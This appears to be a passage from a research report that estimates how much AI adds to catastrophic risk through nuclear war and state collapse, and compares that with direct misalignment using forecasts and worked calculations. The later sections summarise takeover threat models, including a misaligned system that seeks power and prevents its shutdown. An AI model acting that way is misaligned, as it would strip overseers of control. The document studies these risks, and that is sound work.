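*Extinction of the human species* describes extinction as an unlikely direct result of nuclear war. In October 2026, a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* warned that nuclear war followed by famine carries a "non-zero" risk of extinction this century. But Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that the commission relied on expert opinion and a 2022 forecasting tournament, so its warning adds little new evidence about the climate.

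### Could the survivors recover?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez (2020) asked whether each of three disasters would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
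| 90% | 800 million | Major damage and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Her argument begins with the food the dead would leave in shops and warehouses, which could keep some survivors alive for between one and ten years while they learned to farm or fish. Between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers. Discouraging cases include the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they didn't know how the local Inuit hunted.

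The survivors would also live in many separate groups, and humanity would survive if any one of them did. If each of n groups has a probability q of dying out, and their fates are independent:

probability of extinction = qⁿ

Rodriguez considers 8 million survivors split into groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If there are 800 groups of 10,000, the chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45%, though a group that large would probably have a much lower chance of dying out than 99%. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

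Rodriguez acknowledges that the groups' fates may be linked, which would make extinction more likely. For example, a 1% chance of a shock that killed every group, such as a new pathogen, would raise the risk of extinction with 800 groups from 1 in 3,000 to slightly more than 1 in 100.

Clare relied on this analysis for the "second disaster" branch, and the commenter MichaelA objected. Rodriguez had set aside indirect routes to extinction, such as a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation, and had not estimated the risk of a permanent dystopia. MichaelA was more worried about these outcomes than about survivors starving. A damaged society might handle dangerous new technology badly, or rebuild its industry without recovering its political and moral progress.

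Clare replied that recovery would probably take about a century, not thousands of years. Western Europe recovered within years of the Second World War, and one study found that heavily bombed parts of Vietnam were no poorer than other areas 27 years after the war. But those places had help from an intact outside world, which survivors of a global collapse would not have. Clare also conceded assuming that the most dangerous developments would come only after civilisation had recovered. If advanced AI arrived during the recovery, the war could make it more dangerous even if nearly everyone had survived. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 therefore looks too low.

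In a later forum post, Rodriguez released a rough draft from 2019 and 2020 on whether survivors would rebuild an industrial society. Her best guess was that rebuilding would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000 years. Humanity's ancestors have survived natural dangers for about 870,000 years, so she put the risk of natural extinction at 1 in 870,000 a year. From these figures, she estimated a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery.

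That calculation covers only natural threats, so it leaves out wars between survivors. It also assumes that industry would eventually return. Farming began independently in several places, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once, and historians disagree about whether Rome or Song China came close to industrializing. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

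### When a national collapse spreads

A civil war can kill 10 million people without spreading if the country is large enough. The Taiping Rebellion in China, from 1850 to 1864, killed at least 20 million by most estimates. A similar collapse today in China or India, with more than 1.4 billion people each, could easily pass the 10 million threshold. In a smaller country, the damage would have to spread beyond its borders to reach that threshold.

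State collapse could lead to a global catastrophe if a failing government lost control of its nuclear weapons. A rebel group would have to capture a weapon, get past any locks or codes, and deliver it to a target. A single bomb in a city might kill hundreds of thousands of people, still far fewer than 10 million. To cause a catastrophe, a faction would probably need several working missiles, or its attack would have to start a larger war, for example because the victim blamed the wrong country.

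The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 is the most important precedent. It left thousands of warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, but by the end of 1996 all of them were in Russia, and nobody is known to have stolen one. This is encouraging, but the officers guarding the weapons mostly kept obeying orders, and the new governments cooperated. Keeping warheads secure would be much harder in a civil war between parts of the army.

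The wider record is too short to show that such collapses are safe. None of the eight episodes the Task Force recorded in countries with nuclear weapons led to a nuclear attack. But if the true chance of an attack were 31% per episode, there would still be a 5% chance of eight episodes without one.

Foreign armies could also turn a collapse into an international war. During the war in Congo that began in 1998, several African countries sent troops to support opposing sides. By one disputed estimate, 5.4 million people had died from violence, hunger and disease by 2007. In 2015, Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian warplane while both countries were involved in Syria's civil war. The two governments kept the incident from escalating, but they might find this harder if both had sent troops to seize the same nuclear weapons.

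A collapse could also cut off supplies that other countries can't quickly replace. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Russia and Ukraine together supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports. The war drove food prices to record levels, but other suppliers and the partial reopening of Ukraine's ports helped prevent a global famine. To kill 10 million people this way, a collapse would probably have to coincide with bad harvests or lead other countries to restrict food exports.

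AI could affect each of these steps in either direction. It might help guards track warheads or help thieves get past the security around them, and it might help traders find new suppliers or help governments hoard. So even if AI makes breakdown more likely, the odds of breakdown from conflict forecasts can't simply be treated as the odds of a catastrophe.

### How war and rivalry could make AI more dangerous

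Rivalry between countries also affects AI risk, because it can tempt them to neglect AI safety, as Effective Thesis' *Preventing Great Power Conflict* warns. A government that expects war has reason to deploy a system before its engineers have finished testing it, because it fears its rival will deploy one first.

War could intensify the AI race. Clare notes that at the height of the Second World War, Germany and the Soviet Union devoted about 75% of their economies to the war effort. A government at war might direct a large share of its computing power to military AI and dismiss warnings because heeding them would cause delay. But war could slow AI down too. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could leave every AI company short of them for years.

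Rivalry also makes it harder for countries to agree on precautions. Clare cites reports that the United States and Russia blocked progress towards a strong treaty on autonomous weapons. An agreement to limit dangerous AI would be even harder to reach, since each side would have to let the other check what it was building.

Clare's model leaves out the effect of tension without war because its size and direction are too uncertain. Countries that distrust each other may invest in defences that also protect against accidents. They may also adopt different policies, so that one bad decision doesn't harm everyone. Clare suggests that COVID-19 could have been worse if every country had copied the American response. Leaving tension out is reasonable when nobody can estimate its effect, but it means the effect counts as zero in the 1–2% total.

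This omission matters for AI because tension and AI development can reinforce each other. Let r be the share of an initial rise in tension that comes back as further tension after the rise has sped up AI development. If each round has the same proportional effect, and r lies between −1 and 1:

total rise in tension = initial rise × 1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.3, the total rise is 1.43 times the initial one, so a model without the loop would leave out 30% of it. If r reached 1, the rise would have no limit in this simple model. If rivalry mainly produces better defences, r could be negative, and at −0.2 the total would be 0.83 times the initial rise. Nobody has measured r, and it could be positive during a tense peace but negative in a war that destroyed the factories making AI chips.

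## A worked estimate of AI's added risk

Research on cybercrime offers a method for estimating how much AI adds to a harm. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues set out the method in general terms. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by powerful states. The method has six steps:

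1. Define a scenario by choosing an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break the yearly damage into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the cost of a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.
3. Estimate each number for criminals who get no real help from AI, using incident reports, police data and expert review.
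4. Choose tests that measure how capable an AI system is, such as a set of hacking problems.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if criminals had a system that could solve problems up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, multiply them, and repeat many times to get a distribution of yearly losses.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the ranges for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, first separately and then again after discussion. For the other eight scenarios, a language model made the estimates while playing five different experts. With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected losses were higher than without AI in seven scenarios and lower in two. The language model also estimated the ransomware scenario, and its figure for the added damage was much lower than the human experts' figure.

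### What carries over to war

An analyst of war can also break a scenario into steps and use ranges instead of single figures. The main obstacle is the baseline, since researchers have no nuclear wars to count the way they count ransomware attacks. Experts also lack a test they could use to predict how much an AI system will change a president's decisions.

Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, so they also left out what defenders might do with it. That omission would be serious in an estimate of war risk, since every state is both attacker and defender.

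Without a baseline, an analyst can start from a forecast of the total risk and work backwards. The survey by Williams and colleagues gives totals of 5% (experts) and 1% (superforecasters) for nuclear catastrophe by 2045, both including expected AI effects. If RR is the relative risk, the formula for the attributable fraction gives:

risk added by AI = total risk × (1 − 1/RR)

Every relative risk in this table is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real one.

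| Assumed relative risk | Without AI, if the total is 5% | Added by AI | Without AI, if the total is 1% | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.56% | −0.56 points | 1.11% | −0.11 points |
| 1.1 | 4.55% | 0.45 points | 0.91% | 0.09 points |
| 1.25 | 4.00% | 1.00 points | 0.80% | 0.20 points |
| 2 | 2.50% | 2.50 points | 0.50% | 0.50 points |

A relative risk of 0.9 means AI prevents more nuclear catastrophes than it causes, for instance because better warning software lowers the risk more than faster weapons raise it.

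An easy mistake is to treat the total as the baseline and multiply it by RR − 1. With a relative risk of 2, that would give 5 points, so AI would appear to account for the entire risk.

An older survey provides a weak check on the baseline. Williams and colleagues report that in 2015, before most of the recent progress in AI, 50 national security experts gave a median 5% chance of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years. The 2024 experts gave the same figure for a smaller catastrophe over a slightly shorter period. This comparison gives no sign that AI has made experts more pessimistic, but the two groups were different people, and much else had changed in nine years.

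### Building the relative risk from steps

An analyst can also estimate the relative risk one step at a time, as in the cybercrime models. Suppose AI makes serious crises between nuclear-armed states 10% more frequent and makes nuclear use 20% more likely in each crisis. Suppose it also makes nuclear use 5% less likely to grow into a war that kills 10 million people, because leaders can communicate faster. These are assumptions too, and together they give:

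relative risk = 1.10 × 1.20 × 0.95 = 1.254

With a total of 5%, AI then adds 1.01 percentage points.

Murray and colleagues divide such a change among its causes by calculating Shapley values from logarithms. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each step's contribution is the same whatever the order of the steps. The logarithms of the three ratios are 0.095, 0.182 and −0.051. Dividing each by the sum of their absolute values gives +29% for more frequent crises, +55% for nuclear use and −16% for better communication.

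Forecasts exist for some of the events behind these steps. In 2022, the forecasters who worked with Wehsener and colleagues gave a 19% chance of an air or naval incident with military casualties between American and Chinese forces before 2028. They thought better tracking might lower the risk by letting the two sides keep further apart. But neither this forecast nor their forecast that neural networks will enter nuclear command systems measures how much AI raises or lowers the chance of an incident.

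In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert gave the proposed moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems a relative risk of 0.80. Using this figure to estimate AI's relative risk as 1/0.80, or 1.25, assumes that the moratorium would remove all of AI's effects and do nothing else.

But the policy covers only some uses of AI and might also reduce the risk in other ways. If it removed only half of AI's net contribution, AI's share of the risk would be 40% and its relative risk 1.67. If AI outside nuclear command systems made war less likely, AI's overall relative risk could be below 1.25. The 0.80 therefore only suggests that many respondents thought dangerous AI in these systems would add noticeably to the risk. They disagreed about how much, with the middle half of the experts' answers ranging from 0.60 to 0.96.

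### From nuclear catastrophe to existential catastrophe

In the case where AI adds 1.0 percentage point to a total of 5%, the amount of existential risk it adds depends on the chance that a nuclear catastrophe permanently ruins humanity's prospects. This estimate uses Clare's figure of a 5% chance that a large exchange causes a severe nuclear winter, and assumes a 1% chance that humanity never recovers from one. The 1% is within the range that Rodriguez's rough draft implies for failing to rebuild industry.

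1.0 point × 5% × 1% = 0.0005 points, or about 1 in 200,000

This calculation assumes that AI makes nuclear catastrophe more likely without making recovery harder. Suppose AI also doubles the chance that a nuclear catastrophe becomes existential, from 0.05% to 0.10%, perhaps by helping a repressive government keep power after the war. The existential risk is then 5% × 0.10% with AI and 4% × 0.05% without it, so AI adds about 1 in 33,000, six times the earlier estimate. The increase is so large because the doubling applies to all nuclear catastrophes, including the four-fifths that would have happened anyway.

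Forecasters could supply the missing probability. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people how likely they thought a nuclear catastrophe was, and how likely extinction from nuclear war was. Dividing a person's second answer by the first gives their implied estimate of the chance of extinction after a catastrophe. But the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, so the result would probably be too high for a war that killed 10 million people. It would also leave out existential catastrophes short of extinction.

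### The parallel chain for domestic breakdown

For state breakdown, the historical record gives a baseline. The Political Instability Task Force recorded an average of 2.9 new episodes a year from 1955 to 2003, before AI could have had much effect. At that rate, about 61 new episodes would occur over the 21 years that the nuclear forecasts cover. Because this baseline excludes AI, the analyst multiplies it by the relative risk instead of dividing.

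If AI made breakdown 10% more likely everywhere, that would mean about 67 episodes. The earlier persuasion example gave relative risks of about 1.03 to 1.35 for one kind of country, but it rested on many assumptions. The next step is to estimate the chance that an episode kills at least 10 million people.

| Chance that a breakdown kills 10 million | Risk over 21 years without AI | Risk with AI | Added by AI |
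|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.61% | 0.67% | 0.06 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.9% | 6.5% | 0.57 points |
| 2.1% | 73% | 76% | 3.3 points |

None of the Task Force's 141 episodes killed 10 million people, so they can't show whether the chance of an episode killing that many is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Even if the true chance were 2.1% per episode, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no such death toll in 141 episodes. A 73% risk is hard to believe, but the reasons for rejecting it come from outside the dataset.

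The worldwide average is also a poor guide to the very populous or nuclear-armed states that matter most. AI could make breakdown 10% more likely on average worldwide but have no effect, or a much larger effect, on the risk in China or India.

Multiplying a baseline risk by a relative risk fails for events that have never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. If no amateurs attempt this today, the baseline is zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the relative risk. A coup in which AI replaces most of the soldiers and officials poses the same problem, so an analyst would have to estimate its probability directly.

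### Which assumptions matter most

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. For the nuclear chain, the range for the total risk is the middle half of the experts' forecasts, and the other ranges are invented.

| Input | Central value | Range | Points added at the low end | Points added at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk by 2045 | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.20 | 3.75 |
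| AI's effect on the frequency of crises | 1.10 | 1.0–1.3 | 0.61 | 1.63 |
| AI's effect on nuclear use in a crisis | 1.20 | 0.8–2.0 | −0.98 | 2.61 |
| AI's effect on growth to 10 million deaths | 0.95 | 0.85–1.2 | 0.54 | 1.84 |

Disagreement about the total changes the size of the answer most, but not whether AI raises or lowers the risk. In this example, only the effect on nuclear use in a crisis is uncertain enough to change the sign by itself. Research on how AI changes leaders' decisions would therefore be especially useful, although the ranges are invented and different ones could change this ranking.

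Setting all three of AI's effects to their low ends gives −2.35 points, and setting them to their high ends gives 3.40. With the total fixed at 5%, AI can't add more than 5 points, however large the relative risk. There is no similar limit on how much it might prevent. A relative risk of 0.5 would mean the risk without AI was 10%.

Holding the estimate of total risk constant can also mislead. Someone who learns that AI is more dangerous than expected should usually raise both the total and the relative risk. Raising only the relative risk implies that the world without AI would have been safer than they previously thought.

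### Overlap between the chains

Adding the nuclear and domestic results can count some catastrophes twice. If a civil war led a faction to fire nuclear missiles that killed 10 million people, the event would belong to both chains. Adding results from the cybercrime models can also cause double counting. One model covers brokers who sell stolen passwords and includes damage from ransomware gangs that buy those passwords, so adding it to a general estimate of ransomware losses would count some of that damage twice.

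The simplest way to avoid counting a catastrophe twice is to sort catastrophes by how people die. The nuclear chain includes every catastrophe in which nuclear weapons kill 10 million people, and the domestic chain includes only the rest. Suppose AI adds 1.0 point through the nuclear chain and 0.57 points through the domestic one, and 30% of the catastrophes in the domestic chain are nuclear. Removing these leaves 0.40 points in the domestic chain, for a total of 1.40.

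Both kinds of catastrophe could happen in the same 21 years, so adding their risks counts some cases twice. If they are independent, correcting for this lowers the increase in the chance of at least one from 1.40 to about 1.34 percentage points. The correction could be larger if the same hostility between states makes both more likely. An analyst also can't add Metaculus's 22% forecast of a third world war to the nuclear total, because some of those wars would be nuclear.

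### Medians, means and correlated inputs

The survey by Williams and colleagues shows that multiplying medians can mislead. Multiplying its medians (20% of 5%) suggests that the AI policy would remove 1.0 percentage point of risk, but the median reduction across individual experts was 0.5 points.

Three imaginary experts show how this can happen.

| Expert | Total risk | Share removed by the policy | Reduction |
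|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 50% | 0.50 points |
| B | 5% | 5% | 0.25 points |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4.00 points |

The median total is 5% and the median share is 20%, which multiply to 1.0 percentage point. The median reduction is 0.5 points, while the mean is about 1.6.

The mean is usually the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it gives weight to small chances of very large effects. It also depends heavily on the most pessimistic forecasters. The Carnegie Endowment describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear attack on London. Their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%. The highest answer alone makes the mean at least 0.0025%, half a million times the lowest answer.

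Correlations between inputs can also change the mean. Suppose the total risk has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 5% and a 25% chance of being 18.5%, and the relative risk has the same chances of being 0.9, 1.25 and 2, respectively.

| How the two inputs are related | Mean risk added by AI |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.45 points |
| High totals always go with high relative risks | 2.78 points |
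| High totals always go with low relative risks | 0.11 points |

The product of the medians is 1.0 point in all three cases. A positive correlation seems more likely if the main danger is that leaders react too quickly to warnings, since this would make nuclear war more likely and faster AI warnings more dangerous. But if the main danger is faulty equipment, AI may be able to help most in the worlds with the highest risk, and the correlation could be negative.

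The width of a range also affects its mean. Murray and colleagues estimate the mean of some quantities by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. If the most likely number of attacks is 5, a range of 1 to 100 gives a mean of about 20, while a range of 4 to 6 gives a mean of 5. They think this helps explain why AI seemed to reduce losses in two of their scenarios. The language model sometimes gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for criminals with AI than the baseline had for criminals without it, so the expected damage fell even where the most likely value hardly changed. An estimate for war could go wrong in the same way if the analyst were more confident about the world with AI than about the world without it.

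## Do war and breakdown outweigh direct misalignment?

In the worked example, AI adds about one percentage point to the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Estimates of the risk from misaligned AI differ by far more than that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of the chance that AI leads to "doom", from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety). Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others use it to mean a permanent loss of control.

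Many of these figures don't separate misalignment from war either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which could be a war. In a 2023 survey described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median 5% chance, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. An AI-assisted war that killed everyone would also count. Estimates of both risks from the same people are more useful for comparing them.

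### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next century, out of a total of 1 in 6 from all causes. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the 1 in 10 combines a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. He attributed about a tenth of the total risk, or 1.7 percentage points, to great-power war, so his estimate for unaligned AI is about six times as high.

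But the 1.7 points cover every great-power war, including those in which AI plays no part. If AI accounted for a fifth of them, as in the worked example, it would add 0.33 points through war, a thirtieth of Ord's figure for unaligned AI. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war itself at only about 1 in 1,000, so most of the 1.7 points must come from other dangers that war makes worse. One of these is unaligned AI, since a country at war may deploy AI recklessly, so Ord's figures for war and unaligned AI can both include the same catastrophe.

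It is also unclear what the 1 in 10 includes. MichaelA, who criticised Clare's model of great-power war, lists five possibilities in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*:

- AI that doesn't try to do what its operators want
- AI that tries but makes a catastrophic mistake
- AI that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator
- AI that follows the values people think they have, when their real values differ
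- AI that destabilises the world as a by-product of ordinary use, for instance by upsetting nuclear strategy

Ord mostly describes an AI system seizing control, but he also mentions builders who want to use AI to win wars. If his estimate for unaligned AI covers that case, it already includes part of the risk from war.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about both dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The institute published the medians for AI, and a companion post gives those for nuclear weapons. In the table, "specialists" means AI experts for the AI forecasts and nuclear experts for the nuclear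 forecasts.

| Outcome | Group | Cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | Nuclear | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| | | AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | Specialists | Nuclear | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| | | AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | Nuclear | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| | | AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | Specialists | Nuclear | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
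| | | AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause either one by 2030.

These forecasts are for total nuclear risk, not just the part that AI adds. Dividing the AI forecast by the nuclear forecast gives the share of nuclear risk that AI would have to account for if its harm through nuclear war were to equal its direct harm.

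| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2% | 40% | 53% |
| Catastrophe, specialists | 35% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 10% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| Extinction, specialists | 100% | Over 100% | Over 100% |

A share above 100% is impossible, so on those forecasts nuclear war can't be AI's more dangerous route. On the superforecasters' forecasts for catastrophe by 2100, AI would have to more than double the risk of nuclear war for the share to reach 53%. For catastrophe by 2030, an increase of about 2% would be enough.

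The calculation treats the AI forecasts as if they were only about misalignment, but the question covered any catastrophe that AI causes. Some teams listed nuclear weapons among the ways AI might kill people. The calculation also leaves out non-nuclear wars and state breakdown.

The forecasts are unreliable. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill 10 million people by 2045, a far smaller disaster. The five-year difference in deadlines is too short to explain this. The change probably reflects different participants and timing, since the tournament took place in the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

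Wording also affects estimates of extinction risk. Members of the public gave figures about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. Nobody has tested how far experts' estimates depend on wording in the same way. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members take AI risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. But superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that later happened, compared with 24.6% for experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. That is a reason not to rely too much on superforecasters' low figures for AI risk, although underestimating progress isn't the same as underestimating danger.

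### Surveys that separate the scenarios

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Each respondent assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". Three scenarios involved misaligned AI: a hostile superintelligence, many AI systems that seek influence and later fail together, and systems that pursue easily measured goals until people lose some of their control over the future. The remaining two were deliberate misuse and a war that would not have led to catastrophe without AI.

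The median share for war was between 10% and 12.5%, about the same as for each of the other four scenarios. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%, at least four times the share for war. With averages instead of medians, the ratio is about three to one. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* puts these researchers' median estimate of an AI-related catastrophe at about 10%. If war accounted for 15% of that, the risk from AI-driven war would be 1.5%, close to Ord's figure for all great-power wars.

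Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave an estimate of 70% or more. Respondents worked in a field built largely around misalignment, although 69% of them had become less worried about the superintelligence scenario since joining the field.

State breakdown wasn't one of the choices, so it fell under "other", which received a median of 20%. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin reports that respondents' descriptions of this category included failures of automated infrastructure and a gradual erosion of values, institutions and human abilities. He rated the routes that don't involve an AI takeover and judged war the most dangerous, because it is fairly plausible and very severe. He considered social decay more plausible but less likely to become existential.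 He describes his scores as initial intuitions, and they don't compare war with misalignment.

A newer survey gives AI a larger role. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, about disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The survey included one scenario in which AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and another in which it is only a capable assistant.

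| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | About 30% | 67% |

Dividing the forecasts for 2100 by the shares implies a total risk of about 6.7% with slow progress and 15% with rapid progress. Subtracting the AI risk leaves 4.7% and 5%, so the risk that experts don't attribute to AI hardly changes, though this calculation is rough because it mixes medians. The experts may expect AI to have little effect on ordinary wars, or they may have counted the wars it causes as AI-related. Some wrote that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others thought several dangers would remain largely separate from AI.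 Because the 67% may include wars caused by AI, it can't be read as the share due to misalignment.

If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert also saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a profound political change, but it could happen without any deaths.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about harm over the next five years. The survey used a much lower bar for catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new precautions, the average expert put the chance of catastrophe at 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, 16.6% from competition between AI developers or states, and about 17% from misalignment. At this threshold, the indirect routes look at least as dangerous as misalignment. But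 a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count, and the categories overlap too much for their probabilities to be added.

### The case for the indirect pathways

AI could help cause a catastrophic war without any further breakthrough, because states already have thousands of nuclear warheads and leaders already misread each other. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen therefore argue that discussions of existential risk should include existing AI systems. Direct misalignment would cause a catastrophe only if developers built much more capable AI, gave it the wrong goals and failed to stop it.

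The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate shows that the need for those steps doesn't make the risk small. By 2070, he gave a 65% chance that people could build AI capable enough to seek power, an 80% chance of strong incentives to deploy it, a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and a 65% chance that some systems would then seek power in very damaging ways. Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, and together they come to about 14%. Further steps brought his estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe down to 5%, which is still larger than most estimates of existential risk from war.

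The indirect pathways also have many steps, but people have observed versions of the early ones, such as false alarms and border clashes, whereas nobody has observed an AI takeover.

Another argument is that many modest harms can add up. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides it into three claims: AI will cause several different harms, these will make one another much worse, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. His examples include disinformation, cheaper weapons and concentrated wealth. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that AI agents don't have unlimited ambitions. So in his model, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, a catastrophe doesn't require an AI takeover.

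Suppose AI has twenty separate effects on the annual risk of catastrophe, and each raises it by 2%. If the effects multiply, the risk rises by 49%, even though researchers might never detect any one of them. If ten of the effects each lower the risk by 2% instead, the total change is almost zero. Bales deliberately focuses on harms rather than benefits, which is a reasonable way to show that a danger deserves attention but doesn't establish that the danger is larger than misalignment.

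### The case for direct misalignment

Most wars end with nearly everyone still alive, including on the losing side, and humanity would probably recover even from a nuclear war. AI accounts for only part of the risk of war. Anyone who accepts the experts' 5% total for nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and puts misalignment above 5% over the same period, must therefore rank misalignment above the nuclear risk that AI adds.

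Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so civilization could not recover. In their account, developers train a modern AI system on a huge number of examples rather than specifying its goals directly, and the goals it ends up with may resemble the intended ones only under the conditions of training. Whatever its goals, a system far more capable than people would have reasons to acquire resources and prevent anyone from switching it off. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure of such a system could leave no one alive to correct it.

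This argument explains why the stakes could be so high, but most of the disagreement is about its earlier steps. Training might produce goals that are imperfect but harmless, or developers might detect harmful goals in weaker systems and correct them. Some teams in the tournament doubted that AI would have a reason to kill people in remote places, or that it could manage it in practice. Others answered that it might use resources people need to survive, and would only have to succeed once. Someone can reject the near-certainty in the book's title and still conclude that misalignment matters more than war, because even a 1% chance of extinction is more than ten times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons this century.

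### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this picture in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to find uses for a new method, test it and reorganise their work around it, and they do this most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Meanwhile, people would keep control through audits, monitoring, security and law, even if no one solved alignment.

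Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and think damage to institutions deserves more attention. Their concerns include inequality, job losses, concentrated power, eroding trust and democratic backsliding, which are close to the early steps of state breakdown. They also warn that restricting AI to a few organisations to prevent a takeover could make society more fragile, because it concentrates power and gives others less chance to prepare.

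Their argument lowers the estimate for misalignment more than it raises the one for war. If armies and ministries adopt AI slowly and test it carefully, its effect on crises should be modest too. But they exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is secret and it develops differently from civilian AI. The speed with which American forces used Maven against Iran suggests that armies at war may accept risks that a hospital or bank would refuse. One can therefore agree with them about civilian life and still expect AI to make war considerably more dangerous.

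### How bad the outcome has to be

War can reach the threshold of 10 million deaths more easily than misalignment can, because existing weapons can kill that many people in a day. To exceed the one percentage point in the worked example, misalignment would need more than a 1% chance of killing 10 million people by 2045.

In the worked example, the contribution to existential catastrophe falls to about 1 in 200,000 (0.0005%). The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, which is 60 times as high, even though they were among the least worried forecasters.

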